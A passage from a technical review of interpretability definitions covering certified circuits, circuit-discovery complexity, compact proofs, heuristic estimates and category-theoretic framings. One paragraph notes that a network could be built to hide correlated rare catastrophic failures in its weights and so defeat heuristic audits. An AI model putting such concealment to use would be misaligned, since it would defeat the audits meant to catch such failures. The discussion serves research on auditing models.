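Dropping the unstable parts made circuits smaller and often better. Accuracy improved by up to 56% on images unlike those used to find the circuits. For a crocodile circuit, the method kept neurons that respond to teeth and dropped one that responds to birds. But the certificate does not establish how closely the circuit agrees with the network, and a search that made the same mistake every time would produce a perfectly stable circuit. A certificate like that of Hadad and colleagues covers one circuit's agreement with the network, but not whether other examples would have led to a different circuit.

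### How hard it is to find a circuit

Finding a small circuit can be harder than checking one. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) classified many versions of the problem for networks made of ordinary layers of neurons. They call a circuit sufficient if it gives the network's answer when it runs alone.

| Question | For a known input | For every input |
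|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit with at most u neurons? | NP-complete | Sigma-2-p-complete |
| Can removing at most u neurons change the answer? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can patching at most u neurons produce a chosen answer? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Do at most u neurons include a member of every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Does the answer survive the removal of any k neurons from a given set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
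| Find a quasi-minimal sufficient circuit | P | Open |

The first row shows how verification makes the search for a circuit harder. Running a proposed circuit once is enough to check it on a known input, but checking that it works on every input is itself a verification problem. The question is then whether there is a circuit that works on every input.

Limiting the number of layers or asking for a very small circuit doesn't make the first question fixed-parameter tractable. Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can even guarantee finding a circuit whose size is within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest.

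The quasi-minimal version is easy because only one part of the result has to be necessary. The algorithm lists the neurons in some order and looks for a point where removing every neuron before it preserves the answer but removing one more breaks it. Such a point must exist because the full network works and the empty one doesn't, and the algorithm can find it by repeatedly halving the list. A network with a million neurons needs only about 20 tests. The result may still contain many useless parts. On the XOR network, searching the parts in order returns all six. If every test has to cover a continuous region, each of the 20 tests also requires a call to a verifier.

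Adolfi and colleagues found two other tractable questions for known inputs. The first, which neurons respond strongly to one set of examples and weakly to another, can be answered in polynomial time. The second, the robustness question in the fifth row, is tractable if the given set is small. With 20 suspect neurons, a program can try all of the roughly one million combinations by running the network once for each. The size of the rest of the network affects only how long each run takes.

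Adolfi and colleagues use these results to explain why popular search methods give inconsistent circuits. A widely used algorithm by Conmy and colleagues removes components one at a time when doing so changes the output little. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard versions of the problem in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. This explanation is plausible, but the hardness results concern worst cases, and trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility in principle but think the evidence so far is against it.

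### Agreement without understanding

Even if a verifier could handle any network, a certified circuit would still only be a smaller network. Hadad and colleagues found that one CIFAR-10 circuit for a picture of a bird contained a filter missing from the sampled version. The filter responded strongly to the area below the bird, where most of the changes to the image were, and the researchers suggest that it may help to stabilise the circuit. The verifier had proved that the circuit stays within its tolerance, but it had not checked this account of the filter. To check it, someone would have to write it as a precise claim about the filter's values, and could then give that claim to a verifier.

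A loose tolerance can also let an empty explanation pass. Near (1, 0), g stays between 1.8 and 2 if neither input changes by more than 0.1. With δ = 0.2, a circuit with neither hidden unit is therefore patching-robust, because patching takes all the values from the full network. Hadad and colleagues had one such case on MNIST, where the search removed every part, and they excluded it from their results.

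Two circuits can also pass the strictest test of agreement and lead to different explanations. In the XOR network, v1 alone and the pair v2 and v4 both return x2 for every input. Someone who finds v1 will say that the network copies x2, while someone who finds the pair will say that it compares the two inputs and then uses x1 to recover x2. A verifier would certify both circuits, and the full network contains the parts for both.

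## Explanations that shorten proofs, and estimates used where proofs are too long

If two explanations of a network both pass a verifier's checks, the checks don't show which is better. One way to compare the explanations is to use each in a proof about the network and see how much work it saves.

The output of the network g, for example, stays the same when x2 changes sign, so someone who has noticed this only needs to check the half of the square where x2 is at least 0. The triangle relaxation's earlier bound of 8/3 for that half then proves the 2.75 claim without a second box or any branching. The symmetry is easy to check from the weights, because reversing the sign of every weight on x2 turns each hidden unit into the other, and both have the same output weight.

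The saving grows quickly with the number of inputs. Suppose a network has 20 inputs and reversing the sign of any one of them never changes the output. Cutting every input's range at zero would produce about a million boxes, but after 20 symmetry checks a verifier has to bound the output on only one of them.

A less accurate explanation gives a weaker bound. The account of g as "double x1 if it is positive, otherwise zero" never predicts more than 2 and is never off by more than 1. This proves that g is at most 3, which isn't enough for the 2.75 claim.

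Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, made this idea into a way of measuring explanations. Their proofs have two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain program never overstates any network's accuracy. The second is a record of running that program on one particular network. The second part is usually much longer, so they measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run. A good explanation should give a short proof and a bound close to the true accuracy, so the method scores simplicity and accuracy together, as *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out. (Gauderis and colleagues, by contrast, measure the length of the explanation itself.)

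### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model had one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 weights. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible sequences.

The researchers worked out how the models do this. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights. The largest number therefore usually dominates the output. They used different amounts of this explanation in 102 proof strategies, of which the table shows five:

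| Proof | Accuracy guaranteed | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.92% | 140 trillion | 1 billion |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 95.3% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| Check combinations of two numbers | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |
| The same, with a simpler way of adding bounds | 34.9% | 2 million | 8,000 |
| Two numbers, with a cheaper treatment of attention | 31.6% | 2 million | 4,000 |

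The last column shows how many numbers someone would still need to describe the model's behaviour if the explanation were right. For the first proof, that means 64 output scores for each of the 16.8 million sequences.

The second proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. For a sequence such as (5, 9, 40, 12), it checks simpler sequences that keep the largest and last numbers and fill the other positions with a single value, such as (5, 5, 40, 12) and (9, 9, 40, 12). If the model is right on all of these, it must also be right on the original. This takes about four million times fewer operations than running the model on every sequence, and the guaranteed accuracy is less than five percentage points lower.

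The third proof also uses the way attention grows with the size of a number. It groups together all the values well below the largest and assumes the worst case for them. This makes the proof another 16 times shorter but loses another 25 points.

In the fourth proof, a small piece of reasoning doubles the guarantee, from 34.9% to 70.2%, with about the same number of operations. Suppose we want the minimum of a sum in which both terms depend on y. If we minimise each term separately, we may wrongly use two different values of y at once, as interval arithmetic did with x2 in g. Gross and colleagues move most of what depends on y into one term before minimising.

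They also found that the guarantee was tighter for models that fitted the explanation more closely, even when the proofs were equally long. This supports using proofs to grade explanations. For measuring a model's accuracy, though, random testing is a strong alternative to a compact proof. A random sample of 10,000 sequences would almost certainly give the accuracy of these models to within 0.1 percentage points. A proof adds certainty, but the best short one guarantees an accuracy of only 95.3%.

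### How small errors spoil a short proof

The bound of 3 for g came from adding the account's largest prediction, 2, to its largest error, 1. These never occur on the same input. The account predicts 2 only where x1 = 1, where its error is zero, and its error reaches 1 only where x1 = 0, where it predicts 0. A proof that doesn't use this fact has to allow for them occurring together.

Gross and colleagues had the same problem on a larger scale. The table of numbers that determines attention in their models almost exactly follows a single simple pattern, which by a standard measure is about 620 times stronger than the next one. But each model stores this table as a product of four smaller ones, and multiplying them out takes time that the shortest proofs are meant to save. When the researchers simplified each of the four separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, their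 bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee on accuracy useless.

The worst-case error grows with depth. Suppose each layer adds an error of up to 0.1 and can double any error it receives. The worst case is an error of about 102 after 10 layers and about 105,000 after 20. In a real network most of these errors might cancel, but a proof can't assume this without showing why. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases no explanation is short enough for a person to read.

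### Addition and permutations

Their models had no layers of ReLU units, which are usually harder to explain. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies such a layer in a transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had described what goes into this layer and what comes out, but they could confirm this description only by trying every pair of numbers.

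Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates an integral. For inputs a and b and a possible answer c,

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(k(a + b - c)),

where φ runs from -π to π and k is a multiple of 2π/59. The right side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve, and the layer adds the rectangles up.

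The error of such a sum depends on how far apart the rectangles are, so Yip and colleagues could bound it from the weights without running any inputs. In their main model, the average gap between neighbouring rectangles was 0.054. If the gaps were all equal, their formula would limit the error to about 13% of the integral's largest value. The real gaps are uneven, so the actual bound is looser but still informative. The bound covers only this layer, not the accuracy of the whole model.

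Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs to choose between explanations. They trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier teams had published different explanations of how networks do this. Wu and colleagues proposed a third, which combines observations from both, and tested it as follows:

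1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. Find the idealised network's margin, which is how far the right answer's score exceeds every other score.
3. Bound how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than this difference. The real network must be right on all of them.

The idealised network is so symmetrical that the second step takes only one run. On average, the whole proof took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks but guaranteed nothing for about half, so the guaranteed accuracy averaged 50.4%. Wu and colleagues also turned one of the earlier explanations into a proof, but it guaranteed nothing for any network.

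When Wu and colleagues examined the networks with poor guarantees, they found that many didn't work as the explanation described. Among the 55 networks with no such discrepancy, the average guarantee was 91.7%. However, a failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one. The earlier explanation had identified real patterns in the weights, and a cleverer proof might have used them to reach a stronger guarantee.

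People had to write each of these proofs by hand for a particular task, which has limited the method to very small models. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to automate this. A crosscoder is like a sparse autoencoder but describes the activations of many layers with one shared list of features. The proof follows these features from layer to layer and adds up the errors. For a small language model with 33 million parameters, this method gave an informative bound within a single layer of neurons but not for the whole model.

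Much of the error comes from several features affecting the same neuron, because the proof tracks only the strongest feature at each neuron and treats the rest as error. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total on average. Training the crosscoder to avoid this overlap raised the share to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy, and to 80% with a 20% increase in reconstruction error. Training may therefore be able to make explanations easier to use in proofs, but a complete proof about even this small model is not yet feasible.

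### Estimates that assume independence

Gross and colleagues suggest that one way around accumulating errors is to estimate what typically happens instead of assuming the worst. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their work, has made this its main approach. A *heuristic argument* estimates a quantity by assuming its parts are independent unless there is a known reason to think otherwise. If someone finds such a reason, they revise the estimate.

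For example, how likely is it that both hidden units of g exceed 1 at a random point of the square?

1. The sum unit exceeds 1 on one eighth of the square, and so does the difference unit.
2. If they were independent, both would exceed 1 with probability 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/64, or about 1.6%.
3. But when both units are on, their values add up to 2·x1, which is never more than 2. They can't both exceed 1, so the revised estimate is 0, which is correct.

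The same approach can estimate the average output of g. The input to each hidden unit has mean 0 and variance 2/3. If we treat it as normally distributed, the unit's average output is about 0.326, so the average of g should be about 0.651. The true average is 2/3, or 0.667. A random sample would need about 1,700 points for its typical error to be this small. The real distribution has thinner tails than a normal one, and correcting for this changes the estimate to 0.668.

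The Alignment Research Center calls such estimates *mechanistic*. It has no exact definition of the word, but the main rule is never to assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a network whose structure suggests an average output of 0. Suppose the network returns 1 on each of 100 tested inputs, out of 2^n possible inputs. An ordinary statistician would estimate the average as 1, while a mechanistic estimate would be only 100/2^n. A mechanistic estimate of 1 would require an explanation of why the network always returns 1.

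These estimates are meant for cases where testing is unreliable, such as very rare failures. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10^-18. Estimating the three probabilities separately would take about three million samples, whereas observing a catastrophe would take about 10^18. But the conditions may not be independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

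The Center conjectures that this kind of reasoning can always do at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computation, given a suitable explanation of the network's structure. The explanation can be at most about as large as the network. It has to help with many questions about the network, because otherwise it could just contain the answer to one.

### Random networks and trained ones

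So far, the Center has had most success with networks whose weights are random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for estimating the average output of such a network from its weights alone. The method works like the calculation for g. It starts with the distribution of the inputs and approximates statistics for each layer in turn, including means, variances and further terms that describe how far the values depart from a normal distribution.

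For networks of a fixed depth and sufficient width n, the method provably can reach the same accuracy as sampling in about 1/n of the time. The proof concerns the average over random weights and assumes polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. With 256 units per layer, the best versions of the method had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling for two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less for four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

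The method was especially good at estimating rare events. It estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would need. That many random samples would usually contain no such event.

Trained networks have been much harder. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of tiny trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The Center has spent most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list:

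| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | How well the Center understands it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Fully |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partly |

The Center judges understanding by measuring surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly guessing a coin toss. An explanation is complete if its total surprise is no greater than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights. For the 10-parameter network, the researchers checked the signs and rough sizes of the weights (14 bits), compared pairs of slopes in four regions (4 bits), and found that two further pairs were equal to within one part in 2,048 (22 bits). The total is 40 bits, which is plausibly about the amount of selection that training had to apply.

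They analysed this network one linear region at a time, as with the four pieces of g. For the 32-parameter network, they used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. Neither method was enough for the 432-parameter network. The researchers worked out roughly what five of its 16 hidden neurons do. One tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest. They used these ideas to hand-build a larger network that was 99% accurate. But most of the original network's other neurons have many connections, and the researchers could not turn their partial explanation into a good estimate of that network's accuracy.

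The Alignment Research Center is open about these difficulties. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates on random networks, because the Center's own methods "break down as the depth grows". *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an overview by one of its researchers, says that the Center doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem in which an estimate has to use a network's learned structure. In *returning to arc* (2026), Paul Christiano, the Center's executive director, puts the chance of achieving its most ambitious goals at about 10%. He considers it very likely that good explanations of networks exist, but less than 50% likely that finding them is not much harder than training the networks. If the plan fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that the Center will know within 6 to 12 months.

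### Certainty or scale

A compact proof can be too weak to be useful, but it can't overstate a network's accuracy, whereas a heuristic estimate can be too high or too low. But the estimate doesn't have to allow for the worst case of every error. If ten errors of 0.1 have independent random signs, they typically add up to about 0.3, but a proof has to allow for a total of 1. This difference grows with the number of errors, so heuristic estimates should in principle work for much larger networks than proofs do.

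The advantage of heuristic estimates over proofs is still mostly theoretical for trained networks. Gross and colleagues proved results about trained models with 8,300 weights, while the Center has not yet succeeded with one that has 432. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the Center's network is recurrent and reuses its weights at every step, and because the Center is trying to match random sampling, which takes much less computation than running every input. Still, nobody has yet shown that heuristic estimates work on trained networks too large for compact proofs.

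Someone who designs a network to mislead its analysts can make a proof about it long or impossible to find, but can't make a correct proof false. It is easier to make a heuristic estimate wrong. In the example of the three rare conditions, the designer could make them always occur together and hide the connection in the weights. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its outputs, and the same might be possible for a network. The Center therefore plans to watch training and record structure as it forms, before it can be hidden, but this would not help someone who has only the finished network.

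### Short proofs that nobody understands

One objection to measuring understanding by proof length is that nobody has to understand the proof. A program could search a network's weights for symmetries like the one in g and use thousands of them to shorten a proof that no person ever reads. People can also learn something true about a network that doesn't shorten any proof, as with the earlier explanation of the permutation networks.

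Gross and colleagues argue that short proofs in practice both require and provide understanding. Their shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, and they could not shorten the parts of a proof about components they didn't understand. They could also learn from a proof that worked. For example, replacing part of a model with its average barely changed the guarantee, which showed that this part hardly depends on the last number in the sequence. But people designed all these proof strategies around an explanation they already had, so it isn't surprising that understanding and short proofs went together. Proofs found by a program might be quite different. Gross and colleagues also acknowledge that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

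The Alignment Research Center accepts the objection and drops the requirement that people understand the explanation. It expects explanations of large networks to be as big as the networks and possibly just as incomprehensible, and wants an algorithm that can use them to make estimates. It calls this approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability". The position is consistent, and the approach may be enough for a developer who needs to know how often a model will do something catastrophic, but it doesn't help a rejected loan applicant who wants to know the reason.

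## What a unified definition would need

A unified definition of interpretability would have to cover both the developer's question and the loan applicant's. We can find out which elements it needs by leaving out one at a time and looking for a case that the remaining definition gets wrong.

### Seven requirements

One older definition calls a method interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results. *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (2024) asks whether this user may use tools. If not, most modern science isn't interpretable either, because it depends on instruments. If any tool is allowed, the user can predict a network's results by running it on a computer, so every network is interpretable. A definition therefore has to specify the user, including their tools and available time. It also has to specify the task, since the million-feature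 linear model is hard to calculate by hand, but questions about a single feature are easy to answer.

A definition has to specify whether an explanation is about one prediction, the whole model, its internal steps or the part of the world it models, because an explanation can describe a model correctly without helping anyone decide what to do. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz et al., 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a model that correctly estimates a person's risk of stroke at 15%. An attribution method then scores how much the person's age, profession, exercise habits and body-mass index contributed to the estimate. The person can't use these scores to work out how to lower the risk, because exercising more would also change their body-mass index, and the model may have learned correlations that aren't causes.

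A definition needs to state which inputs it covers and how much error it tolerates, because otherwise nobody can tell which accounts it accepts. On the square, the network g always returns a number between 0 and 2, so the account "g is always 1" is never off by more than 1. The largest error of the account that doubles x1 when it is positive is also 1, so both accounts pass with a tolerance of 1. If we only consider inputs where x2 = 0, the doubling account is exact and the constant one is still off by up to 1.

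A translation can also perform the computation it is supposed to help explain. If a user "translates" each input to g by running g and writing down the result, they can predict every output by reading it off. Sutter and colleagues' theorem describes the same problem inside a network, where a flexible enough map can run the proposed algorithm itself. A definition has to limit which translations are allowed, but researchers disagree about where to set the limit. Neuroscientists commonly fit linear maps from brain recordings to the features of a model. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, some critics think that allowing arbitrary linear maps is too permissive, while others think it is too restrictive.

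The networks g and k give the same output everywhere on the square but respond differently when hidden units are switched off. At (1, 0), switching off g's second hidden unit lowers the output from 2 to 1, but switching off k's changes nothing because that unit is already off. An engineer who edited k based on how g works would make mistakes, and comparing the networks' outputs beforehand would not have revealed the problem. A definition has to state whether it requires agreement on outputs, which Gauderis and colleagues call behavioural faithfulness, or agreement on internal steps, which they call explanatory faithfulness.

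People can usually explain a large network only piece by piece, so explanations of the parts have to combine. Exact accounts of the kind Barbiero and colleagues describe combine easily. If a user can predict each half of a network, using the same translation where the halves meet, they can predict the whole. Approximate accounts are harder to combine. Suppose one account describes the first half to within 0.1 and another the second half exactly. If the second half multiplies its input by 100, the combined account can be off by 10. Gauderis and colleagues set a tolerance for each component and conclude that accurate parts give an accurate whole, but in general this is certain only when the tolerance is zero. Circuits can fail to combine even when they are exact. In the XOR network with six parts, v1 alone returns x2, and so do v2 and v4 together, but a circuit with all three always returns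 0.

Last, the definition has to specify a test for explanations, how much computation the test takes, and what to conclude from a result of "unknown". For example, the network m, which returns the amount by which g exceeds 2.75, always outputs 0 on the square. An auditor who checks this explanation with interval arithmetic gets "unknown", while one who uses branch and bound gets "holds". If the definition requires only "a verified explanation", the two auditors will disagree about the same network.

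### How the candidates compare

The table compares the main candidates with these requirements.

| Requirement | User prediction | Causal abstraction | Query complexity | Certified circuits | Proof length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User and task | Partly: names the user, but treats the task mainly as what the model predicts | No: leaves out the audience | Partly: names the question but not the user | No: assumes that smaller circuits are clearer | Partly: names the property to prove but not the user |
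| Subject of the explanation | Yes: the model's outputs | Yes: internal steps, at a chosen level of detail | Yes: one decision or the whole model, depending on the question | Yes: one behaviour of chosen parts | Yes: a stated property, such as accuracy |
| Inputs and tolerance | Partly: all inputs, but no tolerance | Partly: clear for an exact match, but the usual score depends on the sample | Yes: all inputs, or a stated probability | Yes: a region and a tolerance | Yes: a set of inputs and a guaranteed accuracy |
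| Limited translations | Partly: they must preserve meaning, which correct predictions can't show | No: the researcher has to add a limit | Not needed: uses the model's own features | Not needed: uses the network's own parts | Not needed: a bad translation can't make a false proof valid |
| Mechanism or behaviour | No: treats g and k alike | Yes: swaps test the internal steps | No: answers depend only on outputs | Partly: patching tests parts, but different circuits can pass | Partly: a mechanism can shorten a proof, but the proof need not use it |
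| Parts that combine | Yes, if exact | Yes, if exact: swaps can involve several variables | No: two features can be irrelevant alone but matter together | No: joining two faithful circuits can break them | Yes: the proof must account for every error, though the bound may become useless |
| Test, cost and "unknown" | Partly: gives the cost of a full table, but no "unknown" | Partly: testing every swap is rarely possible | Partly: gives costs for classes of models, not for one network | Yes: a verifier, with times and timeouts | Yes: counts operations, and a failed proof gives a weak bound |

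None of the five meets every requirement. User prediction is the only one that describes a user, causal abstraction is best at testing mechanisms, and certified circuits and proofs have the clearest tests. These strengths are compatible, so we could combine them. An account would then explain a network to a user, for a given question, under these conditions:

1. The user can answer the question from the account, with stated tools and in a stated time.
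2. For every input in a set X and every intervention in a set I, the account's result is within δ of the network's, after a translation from a stated class T.
3. If the account consists of several parts, the second condition holds for the whole.
4. Anyone who reports on the account names the test, its cost, and whether it returned "holds", "violated" or "unknown".

If I is empty, the definition is a form of user prediction. If I contains swaps of internal values, it is closer to causal abstraction. When the question is what g outputs on the square, the four-piece account passes with δ = 0 for anyone who can add and multiply. But most of the difficulty is in choosing what the definition leaves open. Two researchers could adopt these conditions, choose different sets of interventions, and still disagree about a network.

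### Four meanings of "unify"

A unified definition could be one from which all the others follow. *Actionable Interpretability* aims for this. It treats familiar properties such as sparsity and modularity as ways of meeting its four conditions, and asks other researchers to derive their own criteria from those conditions. Gauderis and colleagues start from two principles, that parts should compose and that shorter explanations are better, and argue that these give counterparts of all four conditions. Each group therefore starts from something close to what the other derives. Neither has proved all of these derivations, so it is too early to tell which starting point is more fundamental.

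A second possibility is a single optimisation problem. Bassan and colleagues express every version of sufficient and contrastive reasons as one minimisation task, but their work also showed how much the versions differ in difficulty. Gauderis and colleagues also minimise a length subject to a constraint, but they count bits instead of features, so the answers to the two problems are not comparable.

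Others want a single scale of measurement. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) rejects the claim that interpretability has no mathematical definition, and quotes definitions that Muggleton and colleagues published in 2018. Those definitions measure how comprehensible a rule is by how accurately people can use it to classify new examples after they study it briefly and it is taken away. The time people spend studying the rule is also recorded. This puts very different explanations on one scale, but it doesn't measure whether a rule matches a network. The doubling account of g is wrong on half the square, but it would probably score higher than the four-piece account.

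The remaining meaning of "unified definition" is a single formal language in which researchers can state all their definitions, even if they disagree about which is right.

### Category theory as a shared language

Category theory is a branch of mathematics that studies processes and the ways they combine. Tull and colleagues use it to draw a model as a *string diagram*, in which wires stand for variables and boxes for processes. The diagram shows only the model's structure, and a separate map assigns a function to each box. A diagram of g could have one box for each hidden unit and one for the final addition.

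An interpretation links the model to human terms at two levels. The abstract level gives a wire or box a name, such as "brightness" for a variable. The concrete level gives meanings to values, such as "dark" for 0 and "bright" for 1. The two levels must be consistent.

Very different models can be compared in this language. Tull and colleagues use it to draw decision trees, linear models, transformers, causal models and quantum models in the same way. The networks g and k have the same outputs but different diagrams, so the language can describe how they differ.

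Some explanations follow from a diagram alone. If no path leads from an input to an output, that input can't affect that output. In one example, the task is to predict how slippery the floor outside a house is. The season affects the rain and the sprinkler, which affect how wet the floor is, and wetness affects slipperiness. Someone who already knows how wet the floor is can therefore ignore the season. Ordinary neural networks are usually fully connected, so their diagrams rule out very little.

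But the language doesn't determine which models are interpretable. Any neural network has a string diagram, and Tull and colleagues describe the interpretation as "extra data" that someone has to supply. They acknowledge that their definition of an interpretation isn't fully formal, because they don't specify what makes a term "human-friendly". They also treat size as a separate question, so they consider a model with a million rules as interpretable as one with three if every variable and rule has a clear meaning. Someone who has to follow the rules might find the larger model less interpretable.

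Their definition also doesn't test whether a label is right, so someone could label g's sum unit "brightness". Gauderis and colleagues, who build on this work, added a test by requiring that someone could reconstruct each component from its explanation. *Actionable Interpretability* lists Tull and colleagues among earlier researchers who provided neither a formal way to verify interpretability nor principles for designing interpretable models. These groups all use category theory but propose different definitions.

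### Three demands that conflict

Ideally, a definition would apply to all networks, require an explanation to agree with the network on all inputs, and come with a polynomial-time test of whether it does. Unless P = NP, no definition can do all three for ReLU networks, because even checking the explanation "it always outputs 0" over a box of inputs is coNP-hard.

Allowing a small error doesn't make an explanation easier to verify. The network built earlier from a 3-SAT formula reaches 1 if the formula has a solution. If there is no solution, its output never exceeds 0, because moving the inputs away from 0 and 1 adds at least as much penalty as it removes from an unsatisfied clause. With one more ReLU at the end, the explanation "it always outputs 0" is either exactly right or off by 1 on some input. Checking it to within any tolerance below 1 is therefore as hard as checking it exactly,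 and multiplying the output by 100 extends this to any tolerance below 100.

We could instead require whoever proposes an explanation to supply a proof, which might be quick to check. But if NP and coNP differ, as most researchers expect, some correct explanations have no short proof.

There are three ways out, and each gives up something:

- **Restrict the networks.** For decision trees, checking a sufficient reason takes polynomial time. Barbiero and colleagues also suggest using a problem's special structure, or replacing the network with a simpler surrogate. A surrogate only moves the difficulty, because someone still has to check that it matches the network. For now, a strict limit on networks would also exclude large language models.
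- **Restrict or sample the inputs.** If the inputs form a short list, we can run the network on all of them. A random sample is enough for many purposes, but not when an attacker can search for the exceptions. A small continuous region is often easier for a verifier in practice, though not in the worst case.
- **Accept "unknown".** The definition can then cover all inputs and all networks, and the test can stop after a fixed time. On large networks, though, almost every answer might be "unknown".

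Researchers can also combine these, and Hadad and colleagues used all three in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*.

The right response to an "unknown" depends on who is using the result. A researcher can leave the question open, but a regulator may have to decide whether a company can use the model. If the regulator treats "unknown" as a failure, it will reject some good explanations, but it will also give developers a reason to build networks that are easier to verify.

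### Several exact definitions instead of one

*The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017) argues that supporters and critics of interpretable machine learning both make the mistake of arguing about the word without settling on a more specific meaning. It recommends that researchers move past the word and decide which definitions to study. On this pluralist view, a bank could use sufficient reasons to explain its decisions, and an engineer could use causal abstraction to find which part of a network to edit, without either having to call the other's definition wrong.

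Several definitions are more useful if we know how they are related. Some relations are easy to state:

- If an account is an exact causal abstraction of a network, it also gives the right outputs. The reverse is false, as the account of g with |x2| shows.
- If a circuit stays within δ of a network on some region, and a user can predict the circuit to within ε there, the user can predict the network to within δ + ε.
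- A proof that a model is at least 95% accurate does not imply that anyone can predict which inputs it gets wrong.

Philosophers of science have a similar view, called explanatory pluralism, that several explanations of the same thing can coexist because they serve different goals or simplify in different ways. But these differences can't account for all the disagreement about networks. Méloux and colleagues fixed both the goal and the kind of simplification, and still found conflicting explanations of a single small network. Several explanations may therefore satisfy even an exact definition tied to one use.

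Regulators seem to need a precise definition of interpretability more than a unified one. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) cites a 2017 review of AI by the UK House of Lords, which noted that some expert witnesses spoke of "transparency" and others of "interpretability" or "explainability", sometimes interchangeably. If a law simply required "interpretability", a company could choose whichever meaning was easiest to satisfy. A single definition would prevent this, but so would a law that gave one exact definition for one purpose. For example, it could require a bank to give each rejected applicant a short list of their features such that, in a stated population, at least 95% of people who share those features would also be rejected.

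The case for a single definition is stronger for comparing methods. One team may now report the size of a circuit and another the length of a proof, with no agreed way to tell which has explained more. Their results would be easier to compare if both teams had to answer the same question about the same network, with the same inputs and tolerance. The choice of explanation would still depend on its purpose. For example, the certified circuits for handwritten digits grew when they had to cover larger changes to the images. A small circuit and a large one could both meet the same definition, and the choice between them would depend on whether someone wanted a simpler explanation or one that covers more images.
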